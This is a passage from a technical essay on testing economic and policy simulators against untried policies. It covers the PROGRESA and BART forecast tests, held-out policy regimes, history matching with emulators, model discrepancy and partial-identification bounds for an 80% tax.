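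A randomized experiment gives a reliable average effect with very few assumptions, but only for the policy it tried. As Todd and Wolpin (2003) point out in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, predicting the effect of a subsidy twice as large requires an assumption about the shape of the response. Researchers who extrapolate with a model of preferences and those who fit a curve to past responses therefore both need assumptions from outside the data. They disagree about which method extrapolates better, and testing both on a held-out policy regime can provide evidence on that.

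### A school subsidy in Mexico

In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school. The government randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group. In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), Todd and Wolpin estimated their model using only families who had not received the subsidy, then predicted the subsidy's effects.

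Nobody in the data had been paid to attend school, but children's wages varied. A child at school gives up a wage, so a subsidy for attending affects the family's choice in the same way as a lower child wage combined with a higher family income. In the model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each existing child goes to school, works or stays at home.

For girls aged 12 to 15, the model predicted that the subsidy would raise attendance by about 10 percentage points. The experimental estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on the method of comparison. The model predicted a similar effect for boys, but the experiment found a smaller one that was usually not statistically significant. The smaller effect may be partly due to chance, since the effects for boys and girls were similar in a larger sample that included families with land.

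The model looks more accurate when judged on attendance rates than on the subsidy's effects. Predicted attendance under the subsidy was within a percentage point of actual attendance for both sexes. But the model underestimated attendance without the subsidy by a few points, and for boys this largely offset the error in the predicted effect. A test of a policy model should therefore score the predicted change as well as the predicted level.

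The worst predictions were for children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age. The model overstated their attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, although these groups were small and the experimental estimates imprecise.

Todd and Wolpin then used the model to look for a better subsidy. They found that the government could drop the payments for grades 3 to 5, which nearly all children attend anyway, and raise the later ones by about 45% at roughly the same total cost. The model predicted that this would raise the share of girls finishing ninth grade by 3.4 percentage points. The redesign is sensible, but it relies on payments larger than any in the experiment, at the stage of school where the model had predicted least well. The successful test therefore provides some support for the new subsidy, but less than for the original.

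Simpler models also did well. Todd and Wolpin's later survey describes one by Leite, Narayan and Skoufias in which families decide about each child separately and do not plan ahead. That model gave reliable forecasts for PROGRESA and for a similar programme in Ecuador. The PROGRESA result is therefore good evidence for modelling the family's choice between school and work, but weak evidence for the more elaborate parts of Todd and Wolpin's model.

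### Forecasting a railway before it opened

Daniel McFadden set up a similar test in the early 1970s, when the San Francisco area was building the BART rail system. His team surveyed commuters before the trains ran and modelled how they chose between driving, carpooling and taking the bus, based on the time and cost of each. The team then added the railway as a new option with its own times and costs.

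The official forecast, based loosely on a cruder model of traffic between zones, put BART's share of work trips at about 15%. As McFadden recounts in ACCESS Magazine (2002), his team forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

Kenneth Train, at the same university, ran a less famous test with worse results. He fitted a model to commuters surveyed before BART and checked it on a sample taken afterwards. The table combines the results in Train (1977), *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, with McFadden's.

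| Share of trips to work | McFadden, predicted | Actual | Train, predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 21.7% | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | 12.3% | 6.8% |

Nearly all of Train's error for BART came from overestimating how many people would walk to the station. The model predicted that 7.5% of commuters would do this, but only 0.6% did (four people in the sample). Train had assumed that walking to a train was like walking to a bus. When he refitted the model to the later data, he found that walking to BART had some drawback the model did not measure.

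Some of the other errors probably came from the inputs. Train took walking times to bus stops from a plan for 1980 that included bus lines nobody had built yet, so the times were too short. A test can fail because the new policy was described incorrectly, even if the model of behaviour is right, so the description is worth checking first.

McFadden's forecast also contained errors that happened to have little effect on the total. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden says the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus. The 6.3% alone makes the method look better than the two tests together justify.

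### A mixed record

Todd and Wolpin's survey describes several other tests, and structural models do not predict best in all of them. In 1982 an American company offered a bonus to older workers who retired. A structural model fitted to earlier years predicted the departures better than a simple statistical model did. In another study, which Todd and Wolpin mention in their Mexican paper, a structural model of careers forecast white-collar employment better than a simpler model did, but blue-collar employment worse.

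A model can also predict the wrong direction of change. Families usually spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they become richer, so a standard model of food demand predicted that PROGRESA's payments would lower this share in Mexican cities, but it rose. The researchers suspected this was because the programme paid mothers, while the model treated each household as a single person. In the data from before the programme, income varied a lot, but who received it did not.

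A model that predicts a policy's effects well in one place can fail in another. A Canadian experiment offered a temporary earnings supplement to welfare recipients who found full-time work. A job-search model fitted to the control group predicted the move into work very well in British Columbia but overpredicted it in New Brunswick. To match the New Brunswick data, the model needed higher search costs there. Todd and Wolpin don't report any way of knowing this in advance, so the model's success in British Columbia would have been a poor guide to its accuracy in New Brunswick.

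### Black boxes and new questions

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, notes that machine learning algorithms now predict bargaining, risky choices and future wages better than classic economic models. But most such comparisons test the models on new data from the same source as the data used to fit them.

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested how well models predict data from a different source than the data they were trained on. They collected data on 44 groups of people who had stated what sure amount of money they considered as good as a given lottery. They compared two economic models of risky choice, expected utility and prospect theory, with two flexible algorithms, including a random forest. When they trained and tested on the same group, both algorithms beat both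 economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but prospect theory's error was on average only 1.06 times the random forest's.

They then trained on one group and tested on another. To make the results comparable, they divided each error by the smallest error any of the models achieved when fitted directly to the second group. A score of 1 means that the model predicted as well as the best model fitted directly to that group. The middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The two models' typical scores overlap, but the random forest does much worse in its bad cases.

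The algorithms did worse mainly when the second group faced different lotteries. In samples from 30 countries, where the people differed but almost all of them faced the same 27 lotteries, all the methods transferred about equally well.

Andrews and colleagues explain this with a small example. Someone values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility theory can fit this exactly with one number for the person's dislike of risk, and a decision tree can fit it by predicting $3 for everything. The same person values a second lottery, which pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, at $11. The fitted theory predicts $10.80, but the tree still predicts $3, even though the lottery cannot pay less than $10.

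An untried tax is a new question in this sense, so the result favours structure. But the analogy is imperfect. Psychologists had developed prospect theory to explain choices between lotteries much like these, and nobody has an equally well-tested theory of how people would respond to an 80% tax. The gap also narrowed when Andrews and colleagues trained on three groups instead of one, so an algorithm trained on several tax regimes might do better than one trained on a single regime. In the few groups where every lottery had the same two prizes, the random forest's error after transfer was about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times in the other groups.

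In a more recent test, arpitrage and Imas trained a neural network on an economy simulated with a New Keynesian model, a standard type in which prices adjust slowly. Muller reports in *Can Transformers Escape the Lucas Critique?* that the network's error was about a tenth of that of vector autoregressions, the usual statistical forecasting method, but that it overshot and oscillated after policy shocks. This is an advance on the methods Lucas criticized. But researchers can simulate as many policy regimes as they want, while a real country has only a handful. New parameter settings may also lie between those in the training data, in which case the network did not have to extrapolate.

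The two approaches can be combined. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a network trained first on data from a structural model and then on real data. The network priced options substantially better than either approach alone. For tax policy, there would be much less real data for correcting the theory, and none for tax rates that have never been tried.

### Simulated people who may have read the answer

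In a simulator like the LLM Economist, whose workers are language models, an analyst can leave an experiment out of the calibration data, but the language model may already have been trained on accounts of it. Dozens of papers discuss PROGRESA, so a model that predicts its results may only be reproducing published findings.

In *Teaching to the Test*, Dunn, Meade and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models were worse at classifying passages from Federal Reserve meeting minutes when the minutes were new to them. Some models did worse on the new minutes. Predicting behaviour is a different task, but researchers should still hold out an experiment whose results were published after the model's training ended, and they should fix the prompts before they see those results.

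A simulator whose agents relearn after a policy change still needs to be tested. In Shi (2025), *Can an AI Agent Hit a Moving Target?*, a simulated household learns by trial and error while money supply growth rises from 0% to 1%. Inflation settles at 1% if the household experiments a lot and at about 1.5% if it experiments less. Only data on real households could show which version behaves more like them.

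### Choosing what to hold back

Setting aside a random tenth of the data, the usual way to test a model, is a poor test of extrapolation because that tenth comes from the same policies as the rest. Keane and Wolpin (2007), in *Exploring the Usefulness of a Nonrandom Holdout Sample for Model Validation*, instead held back people who lived under a very different policy. They modeled women's decisions about welfare, and could hold back such a group because welfare rules varied widely between American states. They found the approach useful for choosing between models. It is also more widely available than an experiment, because experiments and large policy changes that suit this purpose are extremely rare, as they note in the working-paper version.

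The population from the earlier example, in which people earn 100,000 and have different costs of relabelling their income, shows how much the choice of what to hold back matters. Suppose the country has had tax rates of 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45%, and an analyst fits a simulator with a constant elasticity. If the analyst holds back a random tenth of the tax returns, the simulator's average error is about 1 percentage point of income. If the analyst instead fits it to the years with rates up to 30% and predicts the other years, the errors are as follows:

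| Tax rate | Distance beyond the fitted range | Ordinary income, predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5 points | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.4 points |
| 40% | 10 points | 99.7% | 97.7% | 2.0 points |
| 45% | 15 points | 99.6% | 93.3% | 6.3 points |

The error roughly triples over the last five points of tax, a pattern the random test does not reveal. This is a strong reason to distrust the simulator at an 80% rate, where the version fitted to all six rates would be wrong by more than 70 points.

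With several policy levers, the analyst can rank the observed regimes by their distance from the rest, using one of the measures described earlier, and hold back the most distant ones. Holding back several at different distances is best, because a single error cannot show how fast errors grow. The analyst should report the error at each distance, along with the furthest that the test extrapolated and the furthest that the proposed policy would, which here are 15 points and 35 points.

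The errors should also be in units that matter for the decision. In the example, the simulator overstates the extra revenue from raising the tax from 30% to 45% by a little over a tenth, which a government might accept. Comparing the simulator with a simple baseline, such as a prediction that nothing changes, also helps. That prediction would have been hard to improve on for the boys in the Mexican experiment.

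A regime with an extreme policy is usually unusual in other ways too. A state with very low welfare benefits may also have lower wages and cheaper housing, so a failed prediction may have little to do with welfare. Random assignment avoids this problem, which is why the Mexican test is more convincing than a comparison between states. When the analyst can only compare states or years, they can also hold back an ordinary regime. If the simulator predicts that one just as badly, the extreme policy is probably not the cause.

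The most extreme regime is often the most informative one, so holding it back leaves out data that would help estimate the model. Todd and Wolpin suggest testing the model first and then re-estimating it with all the data. They also describe work by Schorfheide and Wolpin on modellers who are rewarded for a good fit and so adjust their models to the data they are given. In one numerical example, the policymaker did best by withholding half the sample, either the whole treatment group or the whole control group. A similar arrangement could work for an economic simulator if a different team keeps the held-out regime and releases it only once.

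### How far a passed test reaches

Andrews and colleagues show how to use past prediction errors to forecast the next one. Their method can cover policy changes if the analyst has before-and-after data on a collection of them. Suppose a simulator has predicted the effects of ten reforms, and the next reform is, in effect, a random draw from the same population. There is then at least a 10/11 (about 91%) chance that the simulator's error on the next reform will be no larger than its largest error on the first ten.

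A policy designer breaks this assumption because its search favours policies that the simulator overrates, whereas governments chose the ten past reforms for other reasons. The 91% figure would therefore be too optimistic for an optimized policy, though reasonable for another ordinary reform.

The test also can't check predictions beyond the most extreme regime in the data. Simulators A and B from the tax example, fitted to tax rates from 20% to 40%, would both pass by predicting income at 45% without error, but they would still disagree about whether an 80% tax raises or lowers revenue. The same would happen if everyone in the relabelling example had a cost of 30,000, since nobody would relabel at any rate in the data.

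## Using emulators and history matching to carry uncertainty to new policies

Many settings of a simulator's parameters may fit the past equally well and still give different predictions for a new policy. In the relabelling example, two distributions of costs both led 7% of people to relabel their income at a 45% tax rate. But raising the rate from 40% to 80% would lower revenue by 46% under one distribution and raise it by 12% under the other.

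An analyst who keeps only the best-fitting setting, as Mi and colleagues did with their roughly 500 candidates, will report one of these answers and miss the other. History matching discards only the settings that clearly do not fit. The analyst then runs the new policy with the remaining settings and reports the range of results.

### Approximating a slow simulator

The search may involve millions of settings, and many simulators are far too slow to run that many times. *June*, an epidemic simulator that represents individual people, takes about ten hours on 64 processor cores for one run of England. Analysts therefore run the simulator at a few hundred settings and use the results to build an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator with an uncertainty estimate for each prediction.

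The usual kind is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar outputs. Before any runs, it gives every setting the same expected output μ and variance σ². After the runs, its prediction for a new setting x is:

- mean = μ + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(f − μ)
- variance = σ² − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x)

Here f lists the outputs of the runs, K contains the covariances between those outputs, and k(x) contains their covariances with the output at x. The variance is zero at a setting the analyst has already run (if the simulator has no randomness) and grows with distance from the runs.

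Suppose the analyst knows that the standard deviation of relabelling costs is 10,000 but doesn't know the average. The analyst runs the simulator with averages of 30,000 and 50,000, and the shares who relabel at a 45% tax rate are 30.9% and 0.6%. Let μ be 15%, σ be 20 percentage points, and the correlation be 0.78 between settings 10,000 apart and 0.37 between settings 20,000 apart.

An average of 40,000 is equally far from both runs, so each gets a weight of 0.78/(1 + 0.37), or 0.57. The emulator's mean is 15 + 0.57 × (15.9 − 14.4), or about 15.8%. Its variance is 400 × (1 − 2 × 0.57 × 0.78), or about 45, so its standard deviation is 6.7 points. The simulator would give 6.7%, so the emulator's mean is about 9 points too high, but that is only 1.4 of its standard deviations.

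### Ruling out settings

The next step is to calculate each setting's implausibility:

I = |observed − predicted| / √(emulator variance + discrepancy variance + observation variance)

The observation variance covers errors in the data. The discrepancy variance covers the gap between the simulator at its best parameter values and the real world. Agent-based simulators usually need a fourth variance, because two runs with the same settings can differ by chance.

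Analysts usually discard settings with an implausibility above 3. *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation* (Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues, 2015) justifies this cutoff by noting that any continuous distribution with a single peak has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of its mean. If the simulator has several outputs, the simplest approach is to use the largest implausibility among them, so a bad miss on one output is enough to discard a setting.

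Suppose the observed share of people who relabel is 7%, with a standard deviation of 1 point for observation error and 2 points for discrepancy. For an average cost of 40,000, the implausibility is |7 − 15.8|/√(45 + 4 + 1), or 1.2, so the analyst keeps this setting. For 30,000 there is no emulator variance, and the implausibility is 23.9/√5, or 10.7. For 35,000 the emulator predicts 24.7% with a variance of 24, which gives an implausibility of 3.3, so the analyst can discard both 30,000 and 35,000.

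The analyst then runs the simulator at some of the surviving settings, builds a new emulator for the smaller region and repeats the process. Each round is called a wave. In the second wave, a run at 40,000 replaces the emulator's rough estimate of 15.8% with the simulator's exact value of 6.7%, and the implausibility falls to 0.1.

The waves can stop once the emulator variance is small compared with the other variances. *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching* (2026) treats this condition as met when more than 90% of the outputs have low emulator uncertainty. The waves also stop if no settings survive. Finding this out is useful because many calibration methods return a best fit even when it is terrible. The analyst can then calculate how large the discrepancy would have to be for any setting to survive. If it is very large, the simulator needs more work.

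### Running the new policy

Now suppose the standard deviation of costs is also unknown. The table gives six settings, all run directly, so none has emulator variance. The last column compares revenue at an 80% tax rate with revenue at 40%.

| Average cost | Standard deviation | Relabel at 45% | Implausibility | Relabel at 80% | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 30.9% | 10.7 | Discarded | – |
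| 40,000 | 20,000 | 22.7% | 7.0 | Discarded | – |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 6.7% | 0.1 | 98% | −46% |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.6% | 2.9 | 84% | −26% |
| 55,000 | 20,000 | 6.7% | 0.1 | 60% | +12% |
| 70,000 | 30,000 | 6.7% | 0.1 | 37% | +48% |

The projection therefore ranges from a 46% loss to a 48% gain. History matching does not assign probabilities to the surviving settings, so the middle of this range is not a best guess. Andrianakis and colleagues recommend reporting such a range, and note that even a wide one can be useful if every result in it leads to the same decision. If the results lead to different decisions, as here, the analyst can look for data for which the surviving settings give different predictions.

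### Birds, farms and HIV

*Calibrating Agent-Based Models Using Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (McCulloch, Ge and colleagues, 2022) applied history matching to several agent-based simulators without emulators. One simulates birds that leave home to look for new territory. History matching narrowed the range for the birds' chance of surviving a trip from 0.95–1 to 0.9606–0.9925, but did not narrow the range for their chance of making one. It therefore removed only about 36% of the parameter space.

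They also tested the method on artificial data, for which they knew the correct setting. History matching kept that setting in 90 of 91 tests. This is reassuring, especially because their cut-off is stricter than the usual one. Their formula has no square root, so a cut-off of 3 discards settings more than about 1.7 standard deviations from the data. But the artificial data came from the simulator, so the tests could not reveal problems caused by model discrepancy.

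McCulloch and colleagues' study of Scottish cattle farms is closer to economic policy. The simulator was originally built to explain why medium-sized farms were disappearing and to predict the effects of Britain leaving the European Union. They made 16 versions of it by including or leaving out each of four influences on farmers' decisions: having a successor, treating farming as a secondary source of income, diversifying into tourism, and hiring a professional manager. They compared each version's results with the actual numbers of small, medium and large farms from 2000 to 2012.

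History matching removed 75% of the versions, leaving four. All four include successors and secondary income, but they cover every combination of the other two influences, tourism and professional managers. A grant for farm tourism could therefore have an effect in two of the surviving versions and none in the others. A second method, which estimates how probable each version is, favoured the two with professional managers, but only one of those includes tourism.

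Andrianakis and colleagues applied history matching to a much larger problem, a simulator of HIV in rural Uganda with 22 parameters. They compared its output with 18 observed quantities, including the share of men and women with HIV in three different years. Each run of the simulator took between 10 minutes and 3 hours. With emulators, the first wave's search took less than five minutes on a cluster of 240 computers, and they estimate that it would have taken about 1,000 years without them.

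After nine waves, only about one part in 100 billion of the original parameter space was left, and 65% of new runs there matched all 18 quantities. Modest cuts to each parameter's range can produce a reduction this large because they multiply across 22 parameters. Cutting each range to a little under a third would be enough. A further analysis found that the data contained almost no information about nine of the parameters.

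Simulations with many men in the high-activity group fit only if those men form new partnerships at a low rate, and simulations with few such men fit only if the rate is high. A prevention programme aimed at the most active men might work very differently in the two cases, and an analyst who picked only one of the surviving settings would miss this difference.

Andrianakis and colleagues warn that the variances should start at their largest reasonable values. An analyst can reduce them later, but increasing them requires starting again, because earlier waves may have discarded settings that the larger variances would have kept.

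In *History matching of a complex epidemiological model of human immunodeficiency virus transmission* (2016), Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues also emulated how much the simulator's results vary by chance, which reduced the number of runs by 43%. In *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (2025), O'Gara applied the method to Covasim, an agent-based simulator of COVID-19.

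### Keeping an emulator accurate under a new policy

If history matching leaves only a few hundred settings, the analyst can often run the simulator itself under the new policy. A policy designer that compares thousands of policies may need an emulator for this step too, and an emulator that is accurate under existing policies may be badly wrong under new ones.

*Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a simulated epidemic. A surrogate is a simpler model that replaces the simulator, as an emulator does. Agents on a grid can catch a disease from their neighbours, and a lockdown stops all infections for several time steps. Dyer and colleagues trained three kinds of surrogate, first on runs without lockdowns and then on a mixture of runs with and without them. The table gives the mean squared error of each.

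| Surrogate | Test runs | Trained without lockdowns | Trained with lockdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard epidemic equations | Some with lockdowns | 2.24 | 0.82 |
| Neural network | Some with lockdowns | 4.94 | 0.35 |
| Both combined | Some with lockdowns | 1.85 | 0.34 |
| Standard epidemic equations | No lockdowns | 0.44 | 1.84 |
| Neural network | No lockdowns | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Both combined | No lockdowns | 0.25 | 0.36 |

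In one example, the combined surrogate trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections. In the simulator, the same lockdown greatly reduced them. An analyst who checked the six surrogates only on ordinary runs would have judged the combined one the best.

Training on lockdowns made all three surrogates less accurate on ordinary runs, but only slightly for the two with a neural network. This lower accuracy is usually worth accepting if the purpose is to compare policies.

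Dyer and colleagues train a surrogate by minimizing its average error over a chosen range of policies. They acknowledge that the average error can be low even when the error for a particular policy is large. A policy designer is likely to exploit such an error, so the analyst should run the full simulator with the policy the designer chooses and add that run to the training data. If the surrogate was wrong, the analyst should repeat the search.

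### The simple machine

More runs can make an emulator almost identical to the simulator, at least in the region they cover, so emulator variance shrinks towards zero. They do not reduce model discrepancy, which is the difference between the simulator and the real world. If a policy designer's uncertainty penalty includes only emulator variance, it therefore leaves out this discrepancy.

In *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (2015), O'Hagan explains the danger with an example from a 2014 paper by Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan. A machine turns effort, x, into work. The simulator assumes work is βx, where β is the machine's efficiency. In reality, friction wastes more of the effort as x increases, so the work is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). The true efficiency is 0.65, which the machine approaches only at very low effort.

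O'Hagan fitted β to noisy observations as if the simulator were perfect. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

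With more data, the estimates become more precise but do not approach 0.65. The predictions are wrong too. With 91 observations at efforts up to 4, the simulator predicts that an effort of 6 will produce 3.43 units of work, with a standard error of 0.07. The true value is 3.00, about six standard errors away.

Using the true efficiency, β = 0.65, would worsen this prediction to 3.90, because the fitted value of 0.571 partly compensated for the missing friction. Likewise, a better estimate of one economic parameter, perhaps from an experiment, may make a simulator's policy predictions less accurate if the old value was offsetting another error.

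### Adding a discrepancy term

In 2001 Marc Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed adding an unknown function δ(x) to the simulator's output and estimating it along with the parameters. The machine's work is then βx + δ(x), plus observation error. They modelled δ as a Gaussian process with mean zero.

This works well within the range of the data. O'Hagan reports that predictions at an effort of 1.5 are accurate and improve with more observations. The estimate of β becomes much less certain, as it should, but it still misses 0.65. For any value of β, some δ makes the sum match reality exactly, so even unlimited data could not separate β from δ.

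More observations at efforts between 0 and 4 do not improve the prediction at an effort of 6. The prediction interval at 6 is wide enough to include the truth, but predictions get worse at higher efforts. Far from the data, the estimated δ returns to its assumed average of zero, so the prediction is again just βx.

The result then depends on what the analyst assumes about δ. Suppose one analyst assumes no discrepancy, and another assumes that friction wastes an amount proportional to x². With unlimited data at efforts up to 4, the first estimates work as 0.565x and the second as 0.642x − 0.0254x².

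| Effort | Reality | No discrepancy | Loss proportional to x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.26 | 2.16 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.39 | 2.94 |
| 20 | 6.50 | 11.30 | 2.68 |

The second analyst's formula is within 0.005 of the true value everywhere in the data and is still accurate at an effort of 6. At an effort of 20, it is off by more than half. The analyst correctly assumed that friction grows with effort, but also needed to know how fast it grows.

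O'Hagan tried a weaker assumption, that δ and its slope are zero at x = 0 and that δ is falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. He expects this to do better, but warns that extrapolation also requires good knowledge of the discrepancy outside the data. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) reanalyses the machine and also finds that Kennedy and O'Hagan's method performs well with an informative prior. It considers rules that make the discrepancy average to zero over a chosen range. The implied efficiency is 0.574 if the range is 0.2 to 4, but 0.628 if it is 0.2 to 1, where friction matters less.

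The relabelling example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the observed shares are 7% at a 45% tax rate and 2.3% at a 40% rate, and an analyst assumes no discrepancy and an observation error of half a percentage point. Only one of the six settings in the earlier table survives, with a mean cost of 40,000 and a standard deviation of 10,000. The projection for an 80% tax is then a 46% fall in revenue, with no spread.

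Suppose, however, that only one person in ten can actually relabel income, and that these people's costs average 23,200 with a standard deviation of 4,200. The share who relabel is then within half a percentage point of the surviving setting's prediction at every rate up to 45%. But at 80%, only 10% relabel instead of 98%, and revenue rises by 87%. This is far above the 48% gain at the top of the earlier range, because every setting in that table assumed that anyone would relabel if the tax were high enough.

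### Choosing the discrepancy for an untried policy

Analysts often base the discrepancy on the simulator's own runs. Andrianakis and colleagues mostly set its variance to a tenth of the simulator's output variance, a choice they describe as an illustration. McCulloch and colleagues used the average error of the farm simulator's remaining versions. For large farms, that average fell from 17.5 in the first wave to 5.6 in the third as they discarded the worst versions. Such rules may be adequate for deciding which settings fit the past, but they give no reason to expect an error of the same size under a new policy.

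Some discrepancies can be detected in the data. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term if the errors that remain after calibration form a smooth pattern. The errors of the straight line fitted to the machine form such a pattern, since the line is too low at efforts below about 3 and too high above that. Refitting the simulator to different parts of the data is another good check. The machine's estimated efficiency would be constant if the simulator were right, but it falls from 0.605 at low efforts to 0.529 at high ones.

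*Where Is My Physics Wrong?* (2026) describes a method for finding a discrepancy that exists only under certain conditions. The test case is an oscillating object that becomes stiffer within one band of conditions. A tax response that begins at a threshold is similar, but the method needs observations from both sides of the threshold.

Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, distinguish two sources of discrepancy. One, internal discrepancy, comes from simplifications whose effects the analyst can test by altering the simulator. Examples of such simplifications are keeping a parameter constant over time and using the same value for every group. The analyst makes several reasonable alterations, runs each one, and records the average change and the variance. Goldstein and colleagues recommend repeating this at different settings,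 because the effect of a simplification may range from harmless to serious depending on the settings.

For instance, an analyst could replace Simulator A's constant elasticity with values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 at tax rates above 45%. The projections for rates up to 45% stay the same. At 80%, the projected changes in revenue from today's level are +52%, +18%, −8% and −29%. Their average is +8%, which is 44 points below the original projection of +52%, and their standard deviation is 35 points. A discrepancy of zero inside the calibrated range and 35 points at 80% is much more reasonable than a constant one. But the 35 depends on the four values the analyst chose, and no data from lower rates can confirm them.

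External discrepancy comes from everything such experiments cannot assess, including responses nobody has thought of. Goldstein and colleagues suggest treating the strength of the simulator's responses as uncertain, instead of adding a fixed error to every output. Suppose a simulator predicts that each extra point of tax lowers hours worked by 0.2%, and the analyst gives this figure a standard deviation of 0.1%. The standard deviation of the predicted change in hours is then 0.5% for a five-point tax rise and 4% for a forty-point rise. The uncertainty therefore grows with distance from current policy, though it would still be too small if people began to respond in a new way.

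As with a missing response, an analyst who cannot estimate the discrepancy can calculate how large it would have to be to eliminate the gain. Simulator A's projected gain from an 80% tax disappears if actual revenue is about a third lower than predicted. The analyst can compare that figure with the simulator's errors on held-out regimes. In the earlier test, the error was already 6% after extrapolating 15 points, so an error of a third after 35 points is plausible. Another option is a worst-case bound, which replaces the probability distribution for the discrepancy with limits on how people could respond.

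## Bounding the response to a policy nobody has tried

Simulators A and B make the same predictions for every tax rate the country has tried but different predictions for an 80% tax. Rather than choose between them, an analyst can state some assumptions about how people could respond and report every result consistent with those assumptions and the data. This approach, which economists call partial identification, usually gives a range without probabilities for the values inside it.

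### Bounds for the tax example

At a 45% tax, the highest rate in the data, reported income is 0.861. If we assume only that reported income does not rise when the tax rate does, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.861 at an 80% tax. Revenue could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.80 × 0.861 = 0.689, which is 96% more than today's 0.352.

If the analyst also assumes that the elasticity is between 0 and 1 at every rate above 45%, the lowest possible income at an 80% rate is Simulator B's 0.313, so revenue is between 29% less and 96% more than today's. The elasticity can vary from one rate to the next, so this range covers Simulators A and B and a simulator whose elasticity jumps from 0.25 to 1 at 55%.

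If we also assume that people respond at least as strongly above 45% as below it, the elasticity is at least 0.25. The table shows revenue compared with today's, and each column adds an assumption to those in the column before.

| Tax rate | Income does not rise with the rate | Elasticity at most 1 | Elasticity at least 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | +10% | +10% | +10% |
| 50% | −100% to +22% | +11% to +22% | +11% to +19% |
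| 60% | −100% to +47% | +7% to +47% | +7% to +36% |
| 70% | −100% to +71% | −7% to +71% | −7% to +47% |
| 80% | −100% to +96% | −29% to +96% | −29% to +52% |

The maximum elasticity limits the possible loss, and the minimum limits the possible gain. Simulator A's projection of 52% more revenue is at the top of the last column. If people respond at least as strongly at high rates, that projection is the best case, although the simulator outputs it as the expected result.

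Whether an 80% tax gains or loses revenue depends on the maximum elasticity assumed. With a constant elasticity at tax rates above 45%, the 80% tax raises more than today's tax only if that elasticity is below 0.66. Saez and colleagues' range of 0.12 to 0.40 would put the gain between 31% and 73%, but those estimates come from much lower tax rates.

### How little theory rules out

Even the assumption that a higher tax does not raise reported income goes beyond standard economic theory. A higher tax gives people a reason to work less, because they keep less of what they earn per hour, but also a reason to work more, because it makes them poorer. Manski (2014), in *Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy*, points out that most empirical models assume hours always move in one direction as take-home wages rise. The current consensus that taxes reduce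 work, which is the opposite of the consensus in the 1920s, may therefore come partly from the models.

The assumption is safer for reported income than for hours, because people can also hide or relabel income. If it were wrong, and income at an 80% tax returned to its no-tax level of 1, revenue would be 127% above today's.

Manski asks what an analyst can predict by assuming only that people prefer more income and more leisure. Suppose a country taxes income at 15% up to $50,000 and 25% above that, and plans to replace this with a flat 20%. Both systems take $20,000 from an income of $100,000. Someone who could earn $150,000 by working full time, and now works at least two-thirds of the time, earns at least $100,000. Under the flat tax, their take-home pay for their current hours would be at least as high as before, but it would be lower for any hours that earn less than $100,000. They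 turned down those shorter hours when the pay was better, so they will still work at least two-thirds of the time.

We cannot use the argument to predict the response of someone who works less than that or who could not earn $100,000. Nor can we use it to predict the response to a rise in the tax rate from 40% to 80%, because every amount of work then pays less than before.

To find out how much it helps to make stronger assumptions, Manski simulated a population with full-time wages from $50,000 to $400,000. People could work full time, three-quarters time, half time or not at all. The existing tax was 20% up to $100,000 and 30% above, and the proposal was a flat 25%. Revenue per person was $7,652 under the existing tax, and its true value under the proposal was $9,211.

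| Assumptions, each added to those above | Revenue per person under the flat tax |
|---|---|
| Only the distribution of wages is known | $0 to $18,969 |
| People prefer more income and more leisure | $593 to $18,969 |
| Within each of two broad wage groups, preferences have the same distribution at every wage | $3,744 to $14,149 |
| Everyone's preferences follow a standard formula (constant elasticity of substitution) | $6,883 to $10,444 |

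The calculation treats each possible ranking of the options as a type of person. A linear programming solver then finds two mixes of types that match the observed choices, one that gives the lowest revenue and one that gives the highest. Each wage group has 24 combinations of income and leisure, which people could rank in about 6 × 10²³ ways. Assuming that people prefer more income and leisure to less reduces this to 7,654 rankings in one group and 4,000 in the other, few enough for the solver to handle.

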